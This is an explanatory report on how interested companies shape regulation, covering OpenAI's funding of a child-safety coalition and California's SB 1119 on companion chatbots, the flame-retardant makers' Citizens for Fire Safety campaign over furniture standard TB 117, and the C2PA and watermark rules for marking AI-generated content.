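On 10 September 2026, the day after he signed the two laws on AI auditors, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119. It regulates companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can meet a person's social needs. Large operators must have these chatbots audited if children use them. Operators must also use age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, or protect every user as if they were a child. OpenAI had campaigned for audits and age assurance since January, partly through a coalition that it alone funded. Some of the child safety groups in the coalition did not know who was paying. Critics pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs a company that sells a way to prove one's age. That company stood to gain little from these rules, while OpenAI had much more to gain from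 avoiding stricter ones.

### From rival ballot measures to a joint one

In 2025 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed AB 1064. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit exchanges. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for families, sponsored the bill. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and technology industry groups opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* quotes his veto message, in which he said he wanted to protect children without a rule that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether", and promised to work on another bill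 in 2026. He signed a milder bill, SB 243 by state senator Steve Padilla, which requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind minors to take breaks.

Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure that would have kept minors off certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day and set damages for harm that chatbots or social media caused, according to Ballotpedia's *California Prohibit Certain Uses of Artificial Intelligence by Minors and Smartphone Use*. In December OpenAI proposed a competing measure that mirrored SB 243. CalMatters (2026) reported that, under the terms of both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win. If both had passed and OpenAI's had received more votes, it would have blocked the stricter rules and enacted ones that companies already had to follow.

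The two sides merged their measures on 9 January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI pledged $10m to promote it. The merged version left out the school smartphone ban. It also left out a ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk, according to Redwood City Pulse's *OpenAI, children's advocates join forces on initiative to protect kids from chatbots* (2026).

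Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the joint measure itself and called it the strongest of its kind in the country. Its founder, James Steyer, did not want to confuse voters with competing proposals and said he would pursue "every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot". Chris Lehane of OpenAI told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that the industry needed trust for its "societal license to be able to operate". OpenAI needed that credibility because several families were suing it over suicides they blamed on ChatGPT.

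### The coalition

Three OpenAI lawyers had formed a campaign committee on 8 January, the day before the announcement. It launched publicly on 17 March as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, with 14 member organisations. On 1 April the San Francisco Standard reported that all its money came from OpenAI and that some members had not known this.

*OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) retells the Standard's findings in detail. Zukas writes for a VPN seller, which has its own interest in the subject because people often use VPNs to get around age checks. In February the committee's emails to child safety groups described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared only in small print on an attached flyer. By March the backers had put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the legislature, and the committee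 was asking groups to endorse a set of "core policy principles for AI child safety". Those emails did not mention OpenAI, even in small print. The coalition's home page and members page also left OpenAI out.

Two of the 14 organisations resigned when they learned that OpenAI was funding the coalition. A third organisation said it first heard of OpenAI's involvement when the Standard called. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had discovered OpenAI's role earlier and declined to join. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Golin did not want OpenAI "to write their own rules for how they interact with children". One nonprofit leader, who stayed anonymous, did not accuse the campaign of lying but called its emails "pretty misleading". The emails also named some Assembly members' offices as collaborators,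 but those members told the Standard they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

OpenAI had openly supported the ballot measure, which it announced jointly with Common Sense Media in January. Some groups knew of its role and wrote to ask the company to withdraw the measure. The principles were vague and mostly uncontroversial, so a child safety group could honestly support them whoever was paying. But a group deciding whether to endorse them would want to know that the sponsor had fought AB 1064 a few months earlier. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, said the coalition's website met the "classic definition of astroturfing", which means making a company's campaign look like a popular movement.

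The presentation also affected news coverage. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with a group called" the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. A viewer would have assumed that the group existed before OpenAI got involved. The coalition therefore worked at least partly as a front group, as Citizens for Fire Safety had for makers of flame retardants, although the coalition also had real members and an independent partner, Common Sense Media.

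### What the disclosure rules covered

California's Political Reform Act requires a committee that raises money for a ballot measure to register with the state and report its contributors. The committee must report large contributions within ten business days, or within 24 hours close to an election, and the state publishes the reports online. Its advertisements must also name its biggest funders, which explains the small print on the February flyer. A charity that searched the state's database for the committee would probably have found OpenAI. But the advertising rules are meant to inform voters, and the committee could apparently comply by including a line in an attachment, which a busy director might never open.

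Different rules applied once the campaign moved to the legislature. A company that employs lobbyists must report its spending every quarter, but the report for January to March is not due until the end of April, so the groups that received emails in March could not have seen it. Lobbying reports list how much a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, so a charity could not use them to find out who had written to it. A request to endorse general principles, without naming a ballot measure or a bill, may fall outside both sets of rules.

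A simpler rule would require any campaign that asks an organisation for its endorsement to name its main funder in the request. OpenAI could have complied by adding one sentence. Instead, journalists and the groups themselves identified OpenAI as the funder after the coalition had launched with the groups' names on its website.

Two months after the Standard's report, OpenAI urged groups working on AI policy to "be honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing, and promised to argue "in our own name" (*Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, 2026). The statement dealt mainly with the political group that Greg Brockman helps fund and did not mention the coalition. In August OpenAI supported SB 1119 in its own name, with a letter to the governor and a public post.

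### What the ballot measure and the law require

The joint ballot measure would have required AI companies to use technology to estimate each user's age, according to the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026). The California Legislative Analyst's Office says the companies would also have paid for their own yearly audits.

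SB 1119, which Padilla wrote, regulates similar matters in more detail. The Senate gave it final approval 39–0 on 31 August, and the text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Most of its duties begin in July 2027. An operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious. By default, a child can use an operator's chatbots for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must alert a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

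| | Joint ballot measure | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Technology to estimate each user's age | An age signal from the device or app store, with a fallback method; or child protections for all users |
| Independent audits | Every year | First by January 2029, then every two years; none before 2032 for operators with less than $500m in revenue |
| Who receives the results | Attorney General | Attorney General gets a summary, and the full report on request for cause; the public gets a high-level summary |
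| Who can enforce it | Attorney General | Public prosecutors; children harmed by certain violations, or their parents, can also sue |
| Later changes | Two-thirds of the legislature | Ordinary majority |

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit rules. The longer one bars the auditor and the operator from having a financial interest in each other and requires the audit report to list conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff. It applies only if AB 1405, the law on AI auditors, does not take effect by January 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405, so the shorter version should apply, and AB 1405's general test for conflicts will replace these clauses. In both versions, the operator hires its own auditor.

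### What World sells

Altman co-founded and chairs Tools for Humanity, the company behind World (formerly Worldcoin). World's main product, World ID, is a digital credential that shows an account belongs to a real person who has not registered before. To get the full version, a person looks into an Orb, a spherical camera that photographs the irises. Software then turns the pictures into a code that the network can compare with earlier ones. People can also add a passport to their World ID and use it to prove they are above a certain age without giving their name. In 2025 Match Group agreed to try World ID for age checks on its dating app Tinder in Japan.

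Zukas writes that World markets the product to platforms that must check ages, and argues that OpenAI was lobbying for rules that would create customers for World. Gizmodo makes the same connection more briefly. Neither shows that World took part in the campaign or gives the size of Altman's stake, which a private company need not publish. World also has a cryptocurrency and set aside part of it for investors and staff, who might therefore gain from wider use of World ID even if World ID brought in few fees.

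The connection is weaker than it looks, because World ID is poorly suited to the ballot measure's requirement that chatbot operators sort all their users into children and adults. A World ID can show that someone is an adult, since the Orb service accepts only adults, but most adults do not have one, so a user without one could be a child or an adult. An operator could use it only to supplement another method.

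OpenAI itself uses another method, software that estimates a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed and when the person is active. If the software estimates that someone is under 18, or the user gives an age between 13 and 17, OpenAI puts them into ChatGPT for Teens. When the company introduced age prediction in January 2026, it said adults could correct a wrong estimate by taking a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking company. If OpenAI had wanted to help World, it could have started by using World ID for this check. It may have avoided doing so because the conflict would have been obvious, but the business still went to Persona.

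SB 1119 left even less of a role for World. Operators determine a user's age from a signal that the operating system or app store sends to the app. An earlier California law created that system, and as passed in 2025 it relies on the age or birth date entered during device setup. If no signal is available, the operator must rely on an age determination under the state's law on addictive social media feeds, for which the Attorney General writes the rules. World ID might qualify under that law. Operators can also skip age checks by applying the child protections to everyone.

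Suppose chatbots mistook a million adult Californians for minors, one in ten of them proved their age with World ID, and operators paid World $1 for each check. World would take in $100,000, or 1% of what OpenAI pledged to the campaign. These figures are invented, but they would have to be far too low for such sales to explain the spending. The money would also go to World's owners rather than to OpenAI.

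World could gain more if age checks became routine across the internet. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that on the day Newsom signed SB 1119, he also signed a law that requires social media companies to keep under-16s away from features such as infinite scroll, or off their platforms entirely. Social networks have far more adult users to check than companion chatbots do, although OpenAI's campaign was about chatbots.

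Altman still had a conflict of interest by the National Academies' definition, even if it was a small one. He owes OpenAI impartial judgement about which age rules to support, and he has a private interest in a company that sells age checks. He was also personally involved in OpenAI's support for SB 1119, which O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, traces to a commitment Altman made in 2025. O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, did not mention World in that post or in the letter to Newsom. It would have been easy to disclose the interest and to leave the decision on age checks to executives with no stake in World.

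### OpenAI's head start

OpenAI itself could gain from a rule requiring competitors to build what it already had. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) listed the provisions it supported, including age determination, parental controls and crisis resources, and said that ChatGPT for Teens already provided automatic protections and parental controls. A rival without these features would have to pay to build them, which would give OpenAI the kind of advantage that Salop and Scheffman described.

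The ballot measure would have given OpenAI a larger advantage than SB 1119 does. Estimating age from behaviour takes data and engineering, which a company with hundreds of millions of users can provide more easily than a start-up. Under SB 1119, a start-up can use the signal from the user's device, and it doesn't need an audit until 2032 unless its revenue reaches $500m. It still has to assess risks, build parental controls and test its design with children and parents, so OpenAI keeps some advantage.

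SB 1119 also restricts OpenAI's own product. ChatGPT's memory feature carries information from one conversation to the next, and O'Leary argued that it helps teenagers learn and lets the company notice worrying patterns. SB 1119 requires memory to be off by default for children under 16, and allows it to be on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds only with safeguards. OpenAI praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory", but said further study could improve key provisions. This suggests that OpenAI had more at stake in the memory rules than in any sale of age checks.

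Critics made a similar argument about OpenAI's support for a federal bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). OpenAI endorsed the bill on 13 May 2026, according to *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, and Lehane said technology companies "should treat kids as kids". KOSA would require safer default settings and more parental controls on social media. The version introduced in 2025 would also require independent audits of large platforms, but it expressly did not require age verification, so World had little to gain from it.

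Techdirt's *OpenAI’s KOSA Endorsement Is Regulatory Capture With A Smiley Face* argues that KOSA would ruin small competitors with compliance costs while barely affecting OpenAI. It also suggests that OpenAI may have backed the bill in exchange for Congress dropping bills aimed at AI. That fits poorly with OpenAI's endorsement, which called for separate rules on AI, and with its support three months later for SB 1119, which applies directly to ChatGPT. The argument about costs is stronger, though it would apply to any large company that supported the bill.

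### Stricter rules and lawsuits

The best-documented benefit for OpenAI was avoiding stricter limits on minors' use of chatbots. AB 1064 and Common Sense Media's first ballot measure would both have kept minors from using some chatbots based on what the chatbots were capable of. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. A ban on minors using any chatbot capable of erotic talk could have forced OpenAI to choose between that plan and its teenage users, or to build a separate product for teenagers. The joint measure dropped the ban, and age checks let OpenAI offer erotica to adults while keeping its teenage users.

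Other child safety and consumer groups thought Common Sense Media had conceded too much. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter to legislators from two of them, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California. They objected that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly to cover emotional distress and would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. John Bennett of CITED added that amending it would require two-thirds of the legislature, a serious drawback for rules on a technology that changes every few months. Common Sense Media did not answer these points directly, but said the measure would be the country's most comprehensive law on the subject, whether voters or legislators passed it.

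In March a larger coalition sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, said the measure would limit families' ability to sue. The coalition noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, so a limit on lawsuits could have been worth a great deal to the company. It also cited OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, which is a good reason to require crisis procedures regardless of who campaigns for them.

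Some business groups disliked the ballot measures for a different reason. In April the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but said the legislature should handle the subject because everyone affected could take part there. The legislature's version protects OpenAI less than critics had feared the ballot measure would. A child who suffers actual harm from certain violations can sue for damages, although a claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each child affected by an intentional one. The law also preserves every other legal claim, including the kind families had already brought against OpenAI.

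OpenAI supported SB 1119 anyway. The bill left out the outright ban in AB 1064, but Newsom had rejected such a ban before the coalition existed, so the campaign may have made little difference to that part of the law. It is also hard to tell which other provisions came from OpenAI, because Common Sense Media had been pressing for similar protections before the two became partners.

The audits could test whether OpenAI has the head start it claims. In October 2026, a watchdog group found that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended and that the chatbot posed an "unacceptable risk" to children, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). SB 1119 gives OpenAI until January 2029 to have an independent auditor examine these protections.

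## Flame retardant makers and California's furniture fire rule

In 1975 California began to require that the foam in sofas and armchairs withstand a small flame for 12 seconds, and furniture makers complied by buying foam treated with flame retardant chemicals. When legislators later tried to reduce the use of these chemicals, the three largest companies making them opposed the effort through Citizens for Fire Safety, a group that presented itself as a broad coalition. OpenAI's child safety campaign presented itself the same way years later. Government tests had found that the treated foam gave people no meaningful protection. In 2013 California adopted a different test, which furniture could pass without the chemicals.

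### The 12-second flame

A 1972 law required California's Bureau of Electronic and Appliance Repair, Home Furnishings and Thermal Insulation (the Bureau) to write a fire standard for upholstered furniture. The Bureau's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the 2013 change describes the resulting standard, Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), which tested a sofa's materials separately and focused on the filling. TB 117 did not mention flame retardant chemicals, but manufacturers usually added them to foam so that it would pass the flame test, and a large couch could contain two pounds of them. No other state had a mandatory standard for home furniture, and many manufacturers followed California's for everything they sold, so in practice it became a national requirement.

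In a Chicago Tribune investigation, Callahan, Roe and Hawthorne (2012) report that California adopted the rule because cigarettes were starting fatal fires and lawmakers had tried and failed since the 1920s to require cigarettes less likely to start them. By their account, the chemical makers campaigned to keep and extend an existing rule.

TB 117 applied to furniture makers, while chemical makers sold the flame retardants used to comply with it. The three largest flame retardant makers, Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, made these sales without bearing the cost of compliance. Furniture makers did bear that cost, and in 2012 their trade group welcomed a plan to replace the rule. OpenAI would also have to pay to comply with the federal testing law it wants, which counts against the theory that it is lobbying to sell test tools.

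Tobacco companies had promoted treated furniture first, because it drew attention away from cigarettes. Peter Sparber, a former vice president of their trade group, the Tobacco Institute, helped organise the National Association of State Fire Marshals in 1989 and became its volunteer adviser. For several years he billed the Institute $200 an hour for this work. In 1992 the marshals asked for federal rules requiring flame retardant furniture. Tom Brace, one of the association's founders, said he had not known early on that the Institute was paying Sparber, but insisted that the marshals made their own decisions.

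Sparber later lobbied for the chemical makers and kept working with the marshals. In 2007 he emailed executives at Chemtura and Albemarle about getting furniture shops classed as "hazardous occupancies", a label usually kept for places that handle materials such as petrol. He expected to have to frighten the chemical makers' customers, the furniture makers and retailers, into supporting strict flammability standards. "This is hardball of the first order," he wrote. The classification was never adopted.

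### Citizens for Fire Safety

Citizens for Fire Safety called itself a coalition of fire professionals, educators, community activists, doctors and industry leaders. According to Callahan and colleagues, its only members were Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL. Together, these companies controlled 40% of the world market for flame retardants. The group took in about $17m between 2008 and 2010, all of it from membership dues, assessments and the interest on them. It spent most of the money on lobbying and politics.

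The best-known witness for Citizens for Fire Safety was David Heimbach, a retired Seattle burn surgeon and former president of the American Burn Association. In 2011 he told California legislators about a seven-week-old girl who died after a candle started a fire while she lay on a pillow without flame retardants. He had told them a similar story about a nine-week-old in 2009, and had told Alaska legislators one about a six-week-old in 2010. He also said the group consisted of "many people like me who have no particular interest in the chemical companies".

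The reporters checked the stories against records and found that the babies Heimbach described did not exist. Heimbach said he had been talking about a single infant and had not been under oath. His lawyer later said he had changed details to protect the patient's privacy, which doesn't explain why he invented the candle and the untreated pillow. Associated Press' *Doctor accused of misconduct surrenders license* (2014) reports that Washington state's medical commission traced the real death to a house fire started by an overloaded extension cord. Heimbach accepted the commission's findings, including that he had hidden his paid consulting for the manufacturers, and gave up his licence. The group had paid him $240,000, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Former chief of Harborview burn unit surrenders medical license* (2014).

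The group had already disclosed its industry ties, as the law required. Its tax records gave its mission as promoting the "common business interests" of members in chemical manufacturing, and its filings with California's lobbying regulators named the three companies. But legislators listening to a surgeon describe a dying baby had little reason to look up who paid for his trip, and lobbying forms would not have shown that he had made up the fire. Reporters took more than a year to put the story together, comparing the testimony with records and searching 13 million documents that cigarette companies had released after settling lawsuits.

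Mark Leno, a state senator who had lost votes on the subject for five years, said the investigation "completely altered the debate". Six weeks after the first article, Governor Jerry Brown called for a new standard. The U.S. Senate held two hearings, and Citizens for Fire Safety shut down.

### Whether the chemicals worked

Fire tests are better evidence of whether the rule saved lives than the campaign's dishonesty is, and government laboratories ran several. The Bureau cites a National Bureau of Standards study that found no significant difference between foam made to pass TB 117 and untreated foam. In 2009 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, set fire to upholstered chairs with and without treated foam. According to WBUR (2012), Dale Ray, who oversaw those tests, said the chemicals gave no significant protection and that both kinds of chair produced similar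 amounts of smoke, which kills most fire victims.

TB 117 failed because it tested the foam on its own. In a real fire the cover fabric burns first, and the flames that reach the foam are much larger than the test flame. The CPSC also found that lightly treated foam made the damage from a smouldering cigarette worse, though cigarettes were the reason California had wanted a rule.

Marshall Moore of Chemtura told senators that furniture fires had fallen sharply since 1980, as treated foam became more common. Fires did fall sharply, but over the same years smoking declined and many more homes got smoke alarms. Comparing California with other states would not separate the effects of these changes, because manufacturers also used treated foam in much of the furniture they sold in other states.

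*Fire Hazard Comparison of Fire-Retarded and Non-Fire-Retarded Products*, a 1988 study by Babrauskas, Harris and colleagues, was the industry's favourite evidence. The Fire Retardant Chemicals Association paid for the work, and the National Bureau of Standards carried it out. The researchers had five products, including a television cabinet and an upholstered chair, made with and without flame retardants. They burned a room full of the treated products and a room full of the untreated ones. People in the treated room would have had more than 15 times as long to escape, and the fire there released a quarter of the heat and a third of the toxic gas.

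Manufacturers cited the 15-fold figure as evidence that the chemicals in ordinary household goods saved lives. Vytenis Babrauskas, the study's lead author, told the Tribune that the manufacturers had "grossly distorted" his findings. The treated chair's foam contained three flame retardants, one of which made up 35% of the foam. It weighed 64 kg per cubic metre. Babrauskas explained in the Bureau's *Final Statement of Reasons* that foam in home furniture usually weighs 16 to 29 kg per cubic metre. Real living rooms also contain untreated books, paper and clothes.

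The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, replied that it had only said flame retardants "can provide" the extra time. The 1988 report gives the industry some support, because it describes the treated formulations as "commercially available and in common use". That is hard to reconcile with Babrauskas's later statement that the items were not chosen to represent consumer products. But the report also limits its conclusions to the materials tested and warns against expecting the same improvement from every treated product. The experiment is good evidence that large amounts of flame retardant slow a fire, but TB 117 led manufacturers to use much smaller amounts.

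In 2012 the industry turned to a paper by Matthew Blais of the Southwest Research Institute, who advised the American Chemistry Council. Blais drew on an arson study in which his colleagues had burned 79 pieces of furniture. His main evidence for treated foam was a chair that had burned unusually slowly, a result his colleagues had thrown out as an outlier. Blais said later tests showed it wasn't an outlier. Callahan and colleagues found seven comparisons in the data that isolated the effect of ordinary treated foam, and the fire spread faster in the treated foam in four of them. Seven comparisons can't prove that the chemicals are useless, but they don't support Blais's claim of a substantial benefit.

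### Exposure and health

Flame retardants escape from furniture and settle in house dust. Toddlers swallow more of this dust than adults because they spend more time on the floor. Callahan and colleagues report that toddlers usually have much higher levels of the chemicals in their bodies than their parents do. In American adults, blood levels of some widely used types doubled every two to five years between 1970 and 2004.

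The evidence of harm was less complete than the evidence of exposure. Studies had linked flame retardants to cancer, developmental problems and impaired fertility, but much of this work was on animals. According to the Associated Press' *California Sued Over New Flame Retardant Standards* (2014), the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said as late as 2014 that one major group, the PBDEs, could affect brain development in animals but that the effects on human health were unknown. Official bodies disagreed about chlorinated tris, which manufacturers had taken out of children's pyjamas in the 1970s and later used widely in furniture. In 2006, CPSC researchers estimated that treated furniture would expose children in their first two years to seven times the cancer risk that most regulators accept. A 2008 European Union assessment found no cancer concern for consumers who inhaled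 the chemical or children who swallowed it.

Switching chemicals did not reliably solve the problem. After manufacturers withdrew a PBDE mixture called penta, the Environmental Protection Agency praised its successor, Firemaster 550, although the agency's own scientists doubted it was safe. Researchers later found Firemaster 550's ingredients in house dust and in wildlife as far away as the Arctic.

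There was little sign that TB 117 improved fire safety, so even modest evidence of harm was enough to count against it. A regulator might reasonably accept some uncertain health risk for a large gain in fire safety. *Flame Retardants in Furniture Foam* (Babrauskas, Blum and colleagues, 2011) uses TB 117 as an example of why regulators should consider the environmental effects of a fire safety measure before adopting it widely.

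### The smoulder test

The new standard, TB 117-2013, became mandatory for manufacturers in January 2015. A laboratory places a lit cigarette on a small mock-up of a seat and measures how far the charring spreads within a 45-minute limit. If the cover fabric fails, the manufacturer can put a protective barrier underneath it. The filling has its own smoulder test, which foam can pass without flame retardants. The Bureau chose to test for smouldering because smoking was involved in 44 of the about 50 deaths a year that furniture fires caused among Californians.

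The Bureau had no power to regulate chemicals and did not ban any, and it called any health benefit "ancillary". But it expected many manufacturers to stop using flame retardants once they no longer needed them to pass the test. Furniture makers had been buying the chemicals to pass, so demand depended on what the test measured. The Bureau considers both versions of TB 117 performance standards because neither prescribes a material. But the old version measured how well bare foam resisted a small flame, rather than how a finished sofa burned. The chemicals improved the foam's resistance but hardly affected how the sofa burned.

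The federal mattress standard is further evidence that the choice of test matters. It is much stricter than TB 117 was, but it measures the fire from a whole mattress, so manufacturers can meet it by wrapping the foam in a flame-resistant barrier. When the Tribune had 27 baby mattresses tested in 2012, none of the American-made ones contained significant amounts of chlorinated tris, though 13 of the imported ones did.

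| | TB 117 (1975) | TB 117-2013 | Federal mattress standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Small flame on bare foam for 12 seconds | Lit cigarette on a mock-up seat | Open flame on a whole mattress, measured for 30 minutes |
| Usual or easiest way to pass | Flame retardants in the foam | Cover fabric that resists smouldering | Flame-resistant barrier around the foam |

Furniture makers had their own interest in the new rule. The Bureau based it on a voluntary standard that their associations had recommended and that 80% to 85% of American manufacturers already met. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the new test was the right one. Firefighters also supported the change, and they had no furniture sales at stake.

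Underwriters Laboratories, a product testing company, also wanted an open-flame test. It could expect to earn fees from more testing, but its proposal did not depend on flame retardants. In its experiments, a barrier between the fabric and untreated foam delayed flashover, when a whole room ignites, to more than 20 minutes. The CPSC also found signs that barriers might help. The Bureau left an open-flame test out of the new standard but promised a two-year study of barriers.

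### Chemtura's lawsuit and the national standard

Chemtura sued California in January 2014. According to Willams (2014), the company argued that dropping the open-flame test would lead to more fires and deaths, and that the threat from smouldering cigarettes was declining. Candles and lighters also start fires, so this was a fair argument for a better flame test, but it was a poor argument for keeping the existing test, which had done so little against those fires.

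The industry's trade association had also made a legal argument to the Bureau in 2013. State law required furniture to be "fire retardant", and the same section defined that term by reference to the federal open-flame test for mattresses. The Bureau conceded that the plain wording seemed to support the association, but said the result would be absurd because the mattress test excludes ordinary furniture and would not work on a sofa. Judge Michael Kenny upheld the new standard in August 2014 (Smith, 2014, *Easing of flammability requirements for furniture upheld*). That week the legislature passed a bill requiring companies to disclose which furniture contains flame retardants, according to Earthjustice's *Court Upholds California Standard for Furniture Flammability*.

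The federal government was slower to act. When asked whether to make California's TB 117-2013 a national standard, CPSC staff did not believe that it dealt effectively with smouldering fires (CPSC, 2016). Congress adopted it anyway in December 2020, as part of a large spending and pandemic relief law, and it has applied to new upholstered furniture since June 2021. Furniture makers may still use flame retardants, but the federal standard does not require an open-flame test.

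## Rules for marking AI-generated content and the companies that make the markers

Like California's 1975 furniture rule, the European Union's code of practice on marking AI-generated content does not name the products that companies might buy to comply. The code, which independent experts completed in June 2026, calls for digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark in the images, audio and video that AI companies' systems make. The leading standard for the metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and Google makes a widely used watermark called SynthID. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI help govern C2PA and must also obey marking rules. C2PA's standard is royalty-free, so its members have little to gain from licence fees, but they could gain from deciding which products count as trusted and from controlling the software that reads watermarks.

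### Signed provenance data

Provenance data is information attached to or embedded in a file that records how someone made it, including whether they used AI. Under C2PA's standard, an image generator adds this data in four steps:

1. It writes a manifest, a short record that can name the software, list any edits and state that AI made the image.
2. It runs the image through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and puts the string in the manifest. Changing a single pixel would produce a different string.
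3. It signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key.
4. It attaches a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches that the key belongs to that software.

Another program can then check the record. It recalculates the hash, which will no longer match if someone has altered the image, and uses the certificate to verify the signature. It also checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. C2PA (2025) points out that secure websites have relied on similar chains of certificates for decades.

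A valid C2PA signature does not show that a picture is truthful. Shanley (2026), writing for DigiCert, which sells certificates, explains in *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK* that the signature shows that nobody has changed the image's record since the software signed it. C2PA does not examine the image for signs of AI, and the certificate identifies the software, not the person who used it.

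The data is also easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without the manifest, and many websites discard metadata when they compress an upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social media apps, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. SynthID slightly changes an image's pixels in a pattern that people don't notice but Google's detector can recognise.

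A text watermark affects which words the model chooses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several reasonable options. In a simple version of the technique, a secret key marks half of all tokens as favoured at each step, and the model chooses those more often. A detector with the same key counts them. Ordinary text would contain about 50% favoured tokens, while watermarked text might contain 65%. Ordinary text would reach 65% in only about one in 75,000 passages of 200 tokens, but in 13% of 20-token sentences. SynthID's method for text is more elaborate, but it also needs enough words to work.

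People can remove watermarks. In 2025 researchers at the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a program that strips watermarks from images without any information about how the watermarks work. It succeeded more than half the time in their tests. Detection is also inconvenient, because each company's detector usually finds only that company's watermarks. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, says fact-checkers have to upload an image by hand to each AI company's system.

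The final European code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), concludes that in most cases no single technique is good enough. Metadata carries more information than a watermark but is easier to remove. The drafters also considered forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, and judged it too immature to meet the law's requirements.

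### What the laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output so that machines can detect it. The duty began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Companies may consider cost and the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards".

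California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, became law in 2024. It requires developers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. An amendment, AB 853, delayed the Act's start, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives 2 August 2026 as the date the disclosure requirement takes effect. The disclosure must be consistent with "widely accepted industry standards".

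AB 853 also extended the law to other companies. From 2027, large online platforms must check for provenance data that follows specifications from an "established standards-setting body" and show users what they find. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let people add such data to their pictures. These requirements could help C2PA more than the original law did, because platforms would not have to read a format that one company had invented.

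Neither law requires C2PA, as Shanley acknowledges, although DigiCert would benefit if one did. The EU's code is voluntary and names neither C2PA nor SynthID. Technology companies were less neutral in their own 2024 commitments on deceptive election content. The AI Elections Accord's *The Commitments* gives C2PA's standard and SynthID as examples of suitable methods.

A company can easily comply without SynthID by building its own watermark or buying another. Avoiding C2PA is harder because signatories of the EU code must follow "relevant established standards or best practices" for metadata, and IPTC says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. The main exception is plain text, which can't carry metadata, so a company whose product writes only text needs just a watermark.

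The code allows other techniques, even a single one, if a company can prove that they work at least as well. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the company can rely on its own documented tests, which national authorities may review. A company can also decline to sign the code, but the European Commission says that companies outside it must show that their methods are adequate, and that authorities in different countries will assess them individually. A small company may well decide that using C2PA is cheaper than justifying another technique.

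About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that signed the rules for AI providers.

### Who runs C2PA

C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that gives industry groups a legal structure for writing standards. A steering committee governs the project. Its first members were Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft, the chip companies Arm and Intel, and Truepic, which sells software for verifying photos. C2PA's *Membership* now lists 11 companies on the committee: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. At least six of them offer AI systems that generate images.

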